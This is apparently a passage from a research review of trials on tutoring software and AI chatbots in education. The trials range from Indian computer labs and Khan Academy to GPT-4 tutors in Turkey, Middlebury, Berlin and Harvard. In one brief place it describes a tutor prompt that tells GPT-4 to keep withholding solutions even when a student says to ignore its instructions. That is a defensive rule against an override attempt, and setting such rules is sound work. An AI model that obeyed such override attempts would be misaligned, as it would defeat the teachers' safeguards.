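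A paid after-school center is hard to expand, so *Adapting for scale* (Muralidharan and Singh, 2025) tested a version of Mindspark that government schools could run during the day. Of 80 schools in Rajasthan, 40 were randomly assigned to get a Mindspark computer lab and a locally hired assistant to look after it. Lab sessions replaced between a quarter and a half of normal math and Hindi lessons, depending on the grade. Students often had to share a computer.

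After 18 months, students in the Mindspark schools were 0.22 SD ahead of comparison students in math and 0.20 SD ahead in Hindi. The comparison students had improved by 0.47 SD in math, so Mindspark students learned nearly 50 percent more math. Middle schools with Mindspark had also increased the total time for the two subjects by about 25 percent, mostly by taking time from other subjects. But the effect was about the same in grades where the total matched that of the paired comparison school.

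Students' scores on school exams did not improve. The exams tested the eighth-grade curriculum, but more than 97 percent of the math problems that Mindspark gave eighth graders were below that level, so the exams didn't measure the missing math that students had learned. A parent who cares about exam results might reasonably see this as a failure, but students lost a large share of their exam preparation without doing detectably worse.

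### Khan Academy with and without supervision

The Indian trial that varied supervision, rather than access to Khan Academy, took place in government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh. The schools had had the software for some time, along with teacher training, a helpline and awards for the most active schools. Even so, only 44 percent of registered students had logged in at all during the previous school year.

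*How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* describes a study in which 28 of the 83 schools got a part-time supervisor whose only job was to make the program work. Supervisors ran two Khan Academy sessions a week for each class. They fixed login and internet problems, chose exercises, kept students from playing games, and gave out medals and earphones for regular practice. Schools with and without a supervisor had the same timetable.

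In the main analysis, support raised math test scores by 0.44 SD after 31 weeks. Students practiced 47 minutes a week in supported schools and 7 in the others. An outside agency wrote the test, which makes a gain this large more impressive. However, the analysis leaves out six schools where the researchers suspected cheating on the initial test. Four of them were supported schools that had also dropped out of the program, for reasons such as a lack of devices or internet access.

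When the researchers kept all 28 supported schools in the analysis, students in that group practiced an average of 40 minutes a week, and the intent-to-treat effect was 0.33 SD. This effect is the better estimate for a state deciding whether to hire supervisors, and it is still very large for a program that cost about $14 per student.

The study has several limitations. In the fuller sample, 42 percent of registered students in supported schools and 46 percent in comparison schools didn't take the final test. The rates are similar, but the missing students could still have differed between the groups. One of the three researchers works for Khan Academy. About 15 of the 37 extra minutes that students in supported schools spent practicing math each week were outside school hours. An enthusiastic adult offering prizes might also have raised scores with a good workbook instead of software.

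### What the software needed

In their review of earlier research, Muralidharan and colleagues found no evidence that providing computers alone, at home or at school, improved learning. Access to good software often has little effect too, because few students use it as much as its makers recommend (the "5 percent problem"). Using the software in lessons doesn't guarantee a gain either. Muralidharan and Singh cite an Indian program that lowered scores when it replaced normal teaching, and a large trial of Khan Academy in Brazilian math classes that found no significant effect on average.

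Scheduled time on the software, with someone responsible for it, seems to matter most. The Uttar Pradesh trial is the strongest evidence because it randomly chose which schools got a supervisor. Weaker evidence comes from Rajasthan, where each lab assistant had to cover three or four schools instead of one in the third year, and use of Mindspark soon fell by about half. Use recovered after the program's managers noticed the drop in the usage data and contacted schools. The estimated math gain that year was 0.10 SD, down from 0.14 SD the year before, though a difference that small could be due to chance. Each hour on the software was associated with as much learning as before, so any decline was most likely due to students spending less time on it.

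More time on tutoring software doesn't always help. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* cites a study by Bettinger and colleagues in which 45 minutes of software a week raised scores, but 90 minutes raised them no more than 45 did.

The case for giving students problems at their own level comes mainly from comparing different trials. In the review by Muralidharan and colleagues, programs that let students practice grade-level material at their own pace typically raised scores by 0.1 to 0.2 SD, and the largest gains came from programs that also adapted the material to the student. Adapting the material makes sense where many students are years behind. But the supervisors in Uttar Pradesh began with topics teachers had recently covered and spent only about six weeks on catch-up courses, and their students improved on both grade-level and easier questions.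 Closely matching problems to each student may therefore matter less when students weren't getting much practice before.

There is less evidence about teachers' use of reports. Roschelle and colleagues designed the Maine trial to combine feedback for students with information for teachers, expecting the two to work together. Schools got both or neither, so the trial cannot separate their effects. In Rajasthan, observers found the regular teacher in the computer lab only about half the time, but students still learned more than the comparison group. A teacher's close involvement may be essential for homework software, where the follow-up happens in class, and less important in a lab where another adult keeps students working.

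## GPT-4 in Turkish high school mathematics

A student who gets a chatbot to do the exercises can finish them without practicing. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in the journal PNAS in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues used a randomized trial to measure how this kind of reliance affects learning. They tested two chatbots built on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. One worked much like ChatGPT, and the other had guardrails.

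### How the trial worked

The trial took place at a large high school in Turkey, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11. Each class had four 90-minute sessions during the fall semester, which together covered about 15 percent of the semester's math curriculum. A session had three parts:

1. The teacher reviewed a topic the class had already studied, such as combinatorics, and solved an example or two on the board.
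2. Students worked through a set of practice problems.
3. Students took an unassisted exam, with books and laptops closed. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

Only the second part differed between the groups. Control classes had their textbooks and notes but no devices. "GPT Base" classes also got laptops with a plain GPT-4 chat. "GPT Tutor" classes got the same chat window, but with guardrails. A teacher and a staff member made sure nobody opened another website. Both the practice problems and the exam counted toward students' grades.

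The school already assigned students to classes at random, except for honors classes. The researchers then assigned whole classes to the three groups, within the limits of the timetable and the supply of laptops. Their main analysis excludes the honors classes and students who didn't complete a survey, leaving 839 students in about 43 classes. Independent graders marked the work, so teachers' expectations of their own students couldn't affect the scores.

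### What the guardrails contained

The two chatbots differed only in their prompts, the hidden instructions that GPT-4 received before the student's first message. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, prints both prompts for an 11th-grade problem on finding the equation of the line through (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0.

The GPT Base prompt was a few sentences long. It instructed GPT-4 to help the student through the problem and to follow the student's instructions carefully. Students who asked for an answer usually got one.

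The GPT Tutor prompt was much longer. It told GPT-4 to:

- ask to see the student's work before giving any help
- explain any mistake, then give a hint, which could include the next step
- reveal as little as possible at first, and more if the student stayed stuck
- never give the full solution, even if the student told it to ignore its instructions
- confirm whether an answer the student proposed was right, and ask for an explanation if the student had reached it without help.

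Teachers at the school then added notes on each problem. For this one, they gave the correct answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and the steps to reach it: find the slope of the original line (2/3), recall that parallel lines have the same slope, write y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2), and simplify. They also listed likely mistakes. If a student said the slope was 2, for example, GPT-4 was to point out that the equation wasn't yet in the form that shows the slope.

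GPT-4 needed the teachers' solutions in its prompt because it often got the problems wrong. The researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and only 51 percent of the replies were correct. In 42 percent the method was wrong, and in 8 percent only the calculation was wrong. A tutor working from a wrong solution would reject correct steps and hint at incorrect ones. With the teachers' solution, GPT-4 only had to compare the student's work with it.

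Gold and Geng built a similar tutor for an introductory data science course with 127 students at Boston University. They gave GPT-4 the homework and its solutions and told it to reply with leading questions. Because a chatbot that has the solutions can reveal them, they coded the logged conversations for how much of the answer the tutor gave away.

### Better practice, worse exams

Both chatbots greatly improved students' practice scores, but neither improved their exam scores:

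| | Practice score, out of 100 | Exam score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 (+13.7 ± 6.2) | 26.7 (−5.4 ± 4.4) |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 (+36.1 ± 6.4) | 31.7 (−0.4 ± 2.6) |

The brackets show the difference from the control group, with a margin of two standard errors. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent, but students who used it then scored 17 percent lower on the exam than students who had never had AI. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127 percent and had almost no effect on exam scores.

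The loss from GPT Base is about 0.19 SD, with a margin of error from 0.04 to 0.35. The estimate also depends on the method of analysis. The 17 percent figure adjusts for students' previous grades, their teacher and the grader, among other things. The simpler, preregistered comparison gives a loss of 3.5 points, or 11 percent. Other versions of the analysis give losses between 4.1 and 6.9 points. All of them show harm, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 17 percent.

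The result for GPT Tutor is also disappointing. Its guardrails made the chatbot about as useful for learning as a textbook and notes. The margin of error rules out a gain of more than about 0.08 SD, even though the exam was written to match the practice problems, and tutors usually do best on that kind of test.

Students in the GPT Tutor group may have scored so high in practice partly because they could check their answers with the chatbot and keep trying until it marked one correct. Both chatbots narrowed the spread of practice scores within classes, but the spread of exam scores didn't change. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that the weaker students were catching up.

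### Copied answers and wrong answers

GPT Base could have harmed learning by teaching students wrong methods or by letting them copy answers instead of practicing. GPT Tutor's prompt guarded against both, so its better exam results don't show which problem mattered more. Bastani and colleagues examined the chat logs and GPT-4's mistakes to find out.

The logs show that GPT Base students often sought answers. In each of the four sessions, 49 to 68 percent of their first messages about a problem asked for the answer or just pasted in the question, which GPT-4 already had. Only 8 to 15 percent asked for help solving it. At first, GPT Tutor students also pasted in questions, but by the fourth session their most common first message was an attempted answer (24 percent), followed by a request for help (22 percent). Some of the attempted answers may have been guesses. GPT Tutor students also sent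 more messages per problem and spent 13 percent longer in the chat than GPT Base students.

GPT-4's mistakes provide a second test. GPT Base students did much worse on practice problems that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, and errors in calculation hurt their scores about as much as errors in method. High school students can usually spot bad arithmetic if they read a solution carefully, so this suggests they were copying. If they had been learning wrong methods, they should have done especially badly on the matching exam problems. The researchers found no clear sign of that and concluded that copying caused most of the harm.

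Their figures support this conclusion, but not firmly. GPT-4's calculation errors were associated with lower scores on the matching exam problems, but the result is borderline. For problems that GPT-4 always got right, the estimated harm on the exam is 3.5 points (±5.4). This estimate implies that about two-thirds of the harm would have remained if the chatbot had never made mistakes, but the margin is wide enough that all of it might have disappeared.

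Current models rarely get high school problems wrong, so this uncertainty affects what the trial implies for students today. A more accurate chatbot would rarely mislead them, but it would make copying more rewarding, since the copied answer would nearly always earn full marks.

### Students did not notice

After each exam, students estimated how much they had learned and how well they had done. GPT Base students' estimates were about the same as the control group's, although their exam scores were lower. GPT Tutor students gave higher estimates of their own performance than the control group did, although their scores were no higher.

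The researchers also asked how many minutes of exam time students would give up to have the AI's help. GPT Base students offered about two minutes more than control students, and GPT Tutor students nearly four minutes more. Giving up time makes sense for a student who wants a higher exam mark, because the AI raised scores while students had it, so these offers are little evidence of whether it helped them learn.

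Students would have had trouble noticing the harm. They saw their own results but not how they would have done after practicing alone, and they could easily blame a loss of five points out of 100 on a difficult exam. Student satisfaction surveys are therefore a poor measure of whether a chatbot teaches anything.

### How far the result reaches

Students took the exam immediately after practicing, and there was no delayed test, so the trial can't show whether GPT Base students were still behind a month later or had caught up through ordinary homework. Exposure was also short. In a typical session, about 15 minutes passed between a GPT Base student's first and last messages.

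The trial doesn't show that AI made students lose skills they already had, and a few minutes with a chatbot is very unlikely to have done so. The control group practiced for the exam, while many GPT Base students copied answers and missed that practice. The sessions didn't begin with a test, so nobody knows how much either group improved.

The trial probably encouraged copying by counting practice problems toward the final grade, which rewarded students for copying correct answers. But the setting was unusually favorable to GPT Tutor, because its students couldn't switch to an ordinary chatbot. At home they could switch, or they could ignore a tutor that withholds answers, as many students did with Khanmigo in Tennessee.

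The comparison between the two chatbots also doesn't isolate the effect of the rule against giving answers. Besides that rule, GPT Tutor had correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and any of the three could have prevented the harm. A company that adds only "don't give the answer" to a chatbot's prompt can't assume it will get the same result.

Unrestricted AI doesn't always reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes found that it raised unassisted test scores at Middlebury. In *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?* (Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, 2026), 572 people studied a new topic with web browsing only, AI assistance or a more guided form of AI. AI had no overall effect on their scores on an exam taken without it. The type of task may explain some of the difference. People who are new to a topic need explanations, which a chatbot is good at giving, while the Turkish students had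 already been taught the topic and needed to practice solving problems.

Few other good studies can help settle the question. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, searched a collection of over 800 papers and found only 20 with strong causal evidence. They concluded that tools with guardrails "show more promise" than general-purpose ones. In the Turkish trial, the advantage of guardrails was avoiding a loss.

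### A "learning penalty" in Chinese schools

A much larger study found the same pattern over a longer period, though without randomization. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. The data cover 30 months up to June 2025, during which the share of students using AI rose from almost none to about 80 percent. Students chose their own tools, mostly general-purpose chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek, and used them however they liked.

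The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. For students who started using AI in January 2024, for example, they measured how much exam scores changed between December 2023 and a later month, then subtracted the change over the same months among students who never used AI. This removes any constant difference between the groups, such as AI users being slightly better students to begin with, but not the effect of something else that changed in students' lives when they started using AI.

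The results below are percentages of the average score among students who weren't yet using AI:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Homework scores, 6–10 months after starting AI | +18% |
| Monthly closed-book exams, 6–10 months after | −20% |
| High school entrance exam, 2 years or more after | −24% |
| College entrance exam, 2 years or more after | −18% |

The time students took to finish a homework assignment fell from 64 minutes to about 45. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81 percent finished in under 50 minutes, faster than the quickest students without AI. These students had high homework scores and low exam scores, which is what copying would produce. AI users who spent as long on their homework as students without AI scored about the same on exams. Spending more time on homework might not help the rest, though, because students who keep working when they could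 copy may differ in other ways.

The losses grew with use. Students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost 5 percent on monthly exams, and those who reported five hours or more lost 30 percent. Scores fell more slowly on the entrance exams, which cover several years of material. A student who had started using AI recently had learned most of that material without it. The delay is consistent with students failing to learn new material rather than losing what they already knew.

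In this study, half of the students who had used AI for more than five months had stopped doing their own homework. *The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay strongly critical of AI in schools, takes its title from the study but misreports the figure as half of all students. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI had lowered the county's average exam score by 9.9 percent by June 2025. The drop wasn't larger because some students didn't use AI and many users had only just started.

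A causal link is plausible, but the study can't establish it as well as a randomized trial could. A student who loses interest in school might start using AI and also stop studying. Strömberg and colleagues reply that the two groups' scores moved in parallel until one group started using AI, and that drops of 20 percent were extremely rare among students without AI. But the starting dates come from a June 2025 survey. Teachers told students to look up when they had registered for their AI tools, but the researchers couldn't check whether students did. If some students guessed the date from when their schoolwork changed, the data would show a sharper break than there was.

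The size of the losses is also hard to believe. Strömberg and colleagues point out that their 20 percent loss is close to the 17 percent in Turkey, but percentages of an average score aren't comparable between tests. In standard deviations, the loss in math was 0.84 SD in China and about 0.19 SD in Turkey. By Kraft's figures, 0.84 SD is more than students in fifth grade or above usually learn in two years, though monthly school exams are narrower than the tests behind those figures. The time students saved on homework was only 5 to 6 percent of their weekly study time. The researchers suggest that homework is especially effective for learning, and that students who copied their weekend homework were probably copying other work too. Even so, the study is stronger evidence that copying homework harms learning than it is of the size of the harm.

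*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that generative AI has reduced both the time students spend on math problems and how much they learn from them. Most of the researchers work for the educational publisher McGraw Hill.

In the Chinese county, the harm seems to have shrunk over time. Students who had been using AI for five months were about 25 percent behind in early 2023 but 16 percent behind in June 2025, even though the chatbots had become much better at homework. The loss also shrank among students who had all started in October 2022, so the change wasn't due only to different students taking up AI. Students or teachers may have been adapting.

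## Ordinary ChatGPT in timed study at Middlebury College

Plain GPT-4 hurt the Turkish students, who needed practice, but a chatbot may help students more when they are new to a subject. Contractor and Reyes tested this in spring 2025 with 211 undergraduates and ordinary ChatGPT, without guardrails.

### The experiment

Each student was randomly assigned to study blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing. Few knew much about these topics, and the average score on an opening test was only 30 percent. Students then had 35 minutes to study their topic and write an essay of about 500 words. Everyone had a short introductory text and could search the web. The AI group also had ChatGPT open, running GPT-4o. In the chat logs, 56 percent of that group asked it to explain something and 29 percent asked it to draft text.

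Students earned tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes through both correct test answers and good essays, so they had a reason to learn as well as to write well. They had to stay for at least 50 minutes, so finishing early saved them no time. Nobody told them that the second session, a week later, would test them on the same topic, and only 5 percent looked anything up in between.

### Higher scores, and some cheating

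| | Average without AI | Difference with AI | Effect in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test right after studying | 56.3% correct | +7.2 points | 0.28 |
| Test a week later | 50.0% correct | +3.9 points | 0.21 |
| First essay, AI allowed | 5.5 out of 10 | +0.45 | 0.34 |
| Second essay, unassisted | 4.5 out of 10 | +0.33 | 0.24 |

These are intent-to-treat effects, so the averages count students who had access to ChatGPT but didn't use it. The effects on users were 0.41 SD on the first test and 0.30 SD on the second. Studying without AI raised scores by about 1 SD, and access to AI added roughly a quarter to that gain.

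The result a week later is borderline (p = 0.068). If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 7 percent of the time. The margin of error runs from just below zero to about 0.45 SD.

It is also unclear how much the gain faded. It fell by almost half in percentage points but by a quarter in standard deviations, because scores on the second test were less spread out. The AI group was ahead by about a third of a question on the five-question first test and by about two-fifths of a question on the ten-question second test. The difference between the two effects is well within the margin of error.

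Part of the first gain came from cheating. The rules banned outside help during the test, but proctors caught 3 percent of the students without AI breaking them, and the rate was 5.6 percentage points higher in the AI group. In a later survey, 1 percent of the students without AI admitted using unauthorized help, and the rate was 9.6 points higher in the AI group. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for 17 to 22 percent of the effect. When they excluded students who admitted cheating, the effect fell to 0.15 SD. They found no cheating in the second session, so the delayed test is better evidence despite its wide margin of error.

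Results from the second essay support this. Graders who didn't know which group a student was in rated the AI group's essays higher, especially for their use of evidence, although this result is borderline too (p = 0.083). Detection software had flagged much of the AI group's first essays as machine-written, but it flagged almost nothing in the second.

Both groups studied for about 33 minutes on average. The AI group's share of time spent writing was 5 percentage points lower, and its share spent reading and searching was 4 points higher. These shifts amount to less than two minutes, so most of the gain probably came from learning more per minute. Because the sessions were timed, the experiment can't show what happens when students are free to stop. At home, many would use ChatGPT to finish sooner, and Contractor and Reyes caution that their result doesn't imply that AI raises learning overall.

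### A model of explaining and delegating

In the model that Contractor and Reyes use to explain these results, students put effort into research, which means reading and looking things up, and into writing. Both produce knowledge:

knowledge = (a + t) × research effort + b × writing effort

Here *a* and *b* are how much a student learns from a unit of each kind of effort without AI, and *t* is the extra learning from research when AI explains things. Effort also improves the essay, both through the writing itself and through the knowledge the student brings to it. When a student delegates the essay, the AI determines its quality, regardless of how much the student knows.

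An example shows why delegating reduces learning. It sets every constant in the model to 1, as Contractor and Reyes do in their diagram. Each extra unit of effort is harder than the last, and with these numbers the student's best number of units equals the value of one unit. Without AI, a unit of research produces one unit of knowledge, which the student values at 1 for its own sake and another 1 because it improves the essay, so research effort is 2. A unit of writing brings the same benefits and also improves the essay directly, which is worth another 1, so writing effort is 3.

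Now suppose AI makes research 50 percent more productive (t = 0.5):

| | Research effort | Writing effort | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| AI explains, student writes | 3 | 3 | 7.5 |
| AI explains and writes the essay | 1.5 | 1 | 3.25 |

The student who delegates has the same excellent tutor but learns less than a student with no AI, because knowledge no longer improves the essay, so the student has less reason to work for it. With these numbers, AI would have to double research productivity to make up for the lost effort.

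In the model, students have the AI write their essay when its essay is good, when they want the time for something else, or when they place little value on learning. Some would hand in a worse essay than they could write themselves to avoid the work. Before chatbots, a student who cared only about the grade still had to read and write to earn it, and learned something by doing so.

Contractor and Reyes built the model to explain results they already had, and they assumed from the start that AI explanations don't reduce what research teaches, so the model doesn't prove that any of this happened at Middlebury. But they could check its prediction that, once the AI is gone, students who delegated should lose their essay advantage, while students who used the AI to understand the topic should keep what they learned.

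### Students who asked for explanations and students who delegated

A research assistant read the ChatGPT conversations and sorted the students by how they had used it. The table compares each group with all the students who had no AI:

| AI's role | Students | First test | First essay | Test a week later | Unassisted essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained | 46 | +0.34 SD | +0.09 SD | +0.24 SD | +0.23 SD |
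| Explained and wrote | 20 | +0.58 SD | +0.89 SD | +0.28 SD | +0.25 SD |
| Wrote | 7 | +0.29 SD | +1.50 SD | −0.24 SD | −0.14 SD |

The pattern matches the prediction, but the only clear result for the seven students who delegated is that their essay advantage disappeared, unsurprisingly, since the detector flagged 86 percent of the text in their first essays as machine-written. Their test result a week later has a margin of error of about ±0.8 SD, so they could have learned much less than the students without AI or somewhat more. Students who used AI for both explanations and writing scored at least as well on the tests as those who only asked for explanations, so getting some help with the writing didn't obviously hurt them.

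The study randomly assigned access to ChatGPT, but students chose how to use it. The seven who delegated had answered 43 percent of the opening test correctly, compared with 27 percent for those who asked for explanations. The delegators may also have cared less about learning, as the model implies, in which case they would have learned less even without ChatGPT. A fair comparison would be with students in the lab without ChatGPT who would have delegated if they could, but nobody can identify them. The sorting is also uncertain, because when Contractor and Reyes had Anthropic's Claude classify the same conversations, it put 18 students in the delegating group instead of 7.

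Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly steer some learners toward a particular way of using the same AI. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four of them, including the Turkish comparison between GPT Tutor and GPT Base, the steered learners did better on later tests. In one of the other two, by Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, written advice led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but didn't raise their exam scores.

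### Reading with a chatbot

In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) expected that students would delegate less if they had to read before asking for help. They gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study an excerpt from an economics textbook for a test that paid €0.25 per correct answer. One group had only the text, another also had a GPT-4 tutor throughout, and a third got the tutor after reading without it for ten minutes.

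The result was the opposite of the prediction. Students with the tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than those with only the text, while those who had to read first scored 0.13 SD higher, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference between the two tutor groups is borderline (p = 0.066), and the students who had to wait also had less time with the tutor. Still, the experiment doesn't support making students wait. Students with the tutor throughout asked more as they went along, while those who had waited sent a burst of long questions as soon as they could.

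These students had no essay or exercises to hand in and couldn't leave early, so their only use for the tutor was to understand the text. The test came immediately afterward, so nobody knows whether the gain lasted.

A chatbot can also replace a better way of studying. In *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues had 14- and 15-year-olds in seven English schools study two short history passages. Every student studied one passage with a chatbot. For the other, the researchers randomly assigned students either to take notes or to use the chatbot and take notes. Three days later, the students took a surprise test, and the researchers analyzed the results of 344 of them.

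Taking notes without the chatbot worked best. Students remembered 10.8 out of 20 facts from the passage they had taken notes on and 8.8 from the one they had studied with the chatbot. They also understood the note-taking passage better. Adding notes to the chatbot helped much less, raising the score from about 9.0 to 9.7. Yet students rated the chatbot as more helpful than notes, and 42 percent preferred it, while 27 percent preferred notes.

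This doesn't show that the chatbot harmed learning. No group only read the passage, so the chatbot may have been better than reading alone but worse than taking notes. Most of the students also had much more practice at taking notes than at using a chatbot, and the chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which was already old when the experiment took place in 2024.

### Developers learning a programming library

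Even professionals may learn less from a task when AI can produce the result. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 software developers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half could ask a GPT-4o assistant, which could write both programs in full. Everyone then took an unassisted quiz on how Trio works.

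The developers with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for those without it, according to InfoQ (2026), a software news site. The gap is 0.74 standard deviations, but the sample was small, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. The developers with AI weren't reliably faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which was probably good practice. Among those with AI, the patterns of use resemble the ones at Middlebury:

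- Four developers who had the assistant write everything averaged 39 percent.
- Four who repeatedly asked it to find or fix their errors averaged 24 percent.
- Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65 percent, about the same as the developers without AI.
- Two who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it averaged 86 percent.

These groups are tiny, and the developers chose how to work, so the figures are suggestive at best. Shen and Tamkin, who did the research at Anthropic, also had trouble keeping the comparison group away from AI. In their first pilot study, 35 percent of the online workers assigned to work without AI used it anyway, so the researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

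### Giving up when the AI is gone

Students who are used to quick answers might also stop trying when they have to work alone. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in three online experiments with 1,222 adults, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Participants solved a series of problems, and a random half had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given GPT-5 each solution, so participants could get it by typing "answer?" Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. They could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

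| | Solved: no AI before | Solved: AI before | Skipped: no AI before | Skipped: AI before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading comprehension | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but anyone with AI could reach three by copying answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the AI group kept more people who were bad at fractions.

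The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The loss shrank to 0.20 SD, with an uncertainty range of 0.03 to 0.36, and the difference in skipping could easily be chance. This experiment is the largest and best designed of the three, and it provides decent evidence of worse performance but little evidence of giving up. The reading experiment does show more skipping, but its analysis included only 168 people.

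In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst, solving 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people who had never had AI. Participants again chose how to use the AI, so the way they used it may not explain the difference.

These participants faced no penalty for skipping a problem, and losing a helpful tool without warning is annoying. A student with an exam to pass might try harder. Nobody tested the participants again later, so the effect could have worn off within the hour.

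### When AI helps and when it harms

The Middlebury and Berlin experiments, which found gains, paid people for correct answers on the test, and finishing early saved them no time. The developers and Liu's participants earned a flat fee and could stop as soon as they completed the task. Shen and Tamkin also told the developers to work as fast as they could. This fits the model, in which people delegate more when they gain less from learning and more from saving time.

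But rewards and fixed hours aren't enough. The Turkish students had sessions of a fixed length and took exams that counted toward their grades, and plain GPT-4 still lowered their scores. What students have to learn may matter more. The students at Middlebury and in Berlin needed to understand and remember a text, which explanations help with. Solving equations, doing fractions and finding errors in code all take practice, which AI can do in the learner's place. No experiment has varied the kind of learning while keeping everything else the same, so this explanation is the most plausible but not established.

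### Skills not gained and skills lost

Learning less from a lesson is different from losing an ability. To show a loss, researchers would need to measure a skill, give AI to a randomly chosen half of the participants for months, and then test everyone without it. None of these experiments did that. The Middlebury students and the developers were learning something new, so they had no existing skill in it to lose.

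Liu and colleagues come closest, because most adults have learned fractions. In their second experiment, people who had mainly asked for answers had a solve rate 11 percentage points lower on the final problems than on the opening ones. People don't forget fractions in 15 minutes, so the drop more likely came from lower effort or from missing the warm-up that the others got by solving the problems themselves.

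In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 experiment by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither while scalp electrodes (EEG) recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed weaker connectivity between brain regions and had trouble quoting their own essays. In a fourth session, former ChatGPT users wrote without it and again showed weaker connectivity. The experiment is often cited as evidence of lasting damage, but only 18 people returned for that session, so the result is fragile. Connectivity also isn't a measure of ability, and the people who had never used ChatGPT had already had three sessions of practice at writing unaided. *Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning*, an experiment with 50 undergraduates, tested writing directly. Two weeks after writing with or without AI, the two groups scored about the same on an unassisted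 essay, but the margin of error is too wide to rule out a moderate loss or gain.

The evidence from experienced workers is mixed. An observational study of colonoscopy by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) suggests that doctors became worse at finding growths without AI after they started using it. Liu and colleagues point out that such evidence is correlational, so another change in the clinics could be responsible. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment in which working with an AI drafting assistant improved senior patent lawyers' later unassisted work but not that of junior lawyers.

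Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 provided another test, because programmers who had started to rely on it had to work without it. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky of 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub. Less experienced programmers became faster and wrote better code during the ban, while experienced ones became slightly slower at routine tasks. The less experienced programmers' improvement suggests that ChatGPT had not eroded their skills, but it had been public for only about four months, which may be too short for a skill to fade.

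## AI tutors compared with human teachers and tutors

The chatbot trials so far compared AI with textbooks, notes, web searches or unaided work. A school choosing between software and staff also needs to know how AI compares with a person. One experiment compared an AI tutor with a university physics class, and another compared AI tutors with private tutors. In two more trials, AI and human tutors worked together.

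### An AI tutor and a physics class at Harvard

In fall 2023, Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues compared an AI tutor with their own teaching in an introductory physics course at Harvard. They published the results in *Scientific Reports* in 2025 as "AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning". The study included 194 of the 233 students in the course.

The class was a demanding comparison because it used active learning, in which students work on problems with classmates and get feedback from the lecturer before hearing explanations. Students using the AI tutor did the same activities in their own rooms. According to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*, Kestin gave the chatbot the correct solutions and the feedback notes he planned to use in class. He also instructed it to keep replies to a few sentences, reveal only one step at a time,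 and encourage students to try a problem before seeing the answer.

The trial was a crossover, meaning every student got both treatments. In the first week, a randomly chosen group learned about surface tension from the AI tutor while the other group went to class. The groups swapped the next week, when the topic was fluid flow. Students took a short test before and after each lesson.

Swapping the groups keeps a chance difference in their ability from distorting the result. Suppose one group is better at physics and would score 0.5 points higher under any teaching. The AI tutor's lead is then 0.5 points too high in the week that group uses it and 0.5 points too low in the other week, so the average over both weeks is right.

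Students scored 4.4 on average after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class, according to Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled*. They gained about twice as much from the AI lesson, which implies that both groups started at around 2.8. *AI tutoring vs. active learning in physics* (2025) reports that the advantage in an early version of the paper was 0.63 SD after adjusting for students' previous results. The median student spent 49 minutes with the AI tutor, while the class lasted 60. Students also felt more engaged and motivated with the AI.

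An effect of 0.63 SD would be enormous on a standardized test, but these tests covered a single lesson that students had just finished. Potkalitsky points out in *What Are We Buying When We Buy an AI Tutor?* that the team built the tutor around the material its own tests measured. Human tutoring also has large effects on such tests. But the class covered the same material, so the narrow tests probably don't explain why the AI tutor came out ahead, though they may explain why its lead was so large.

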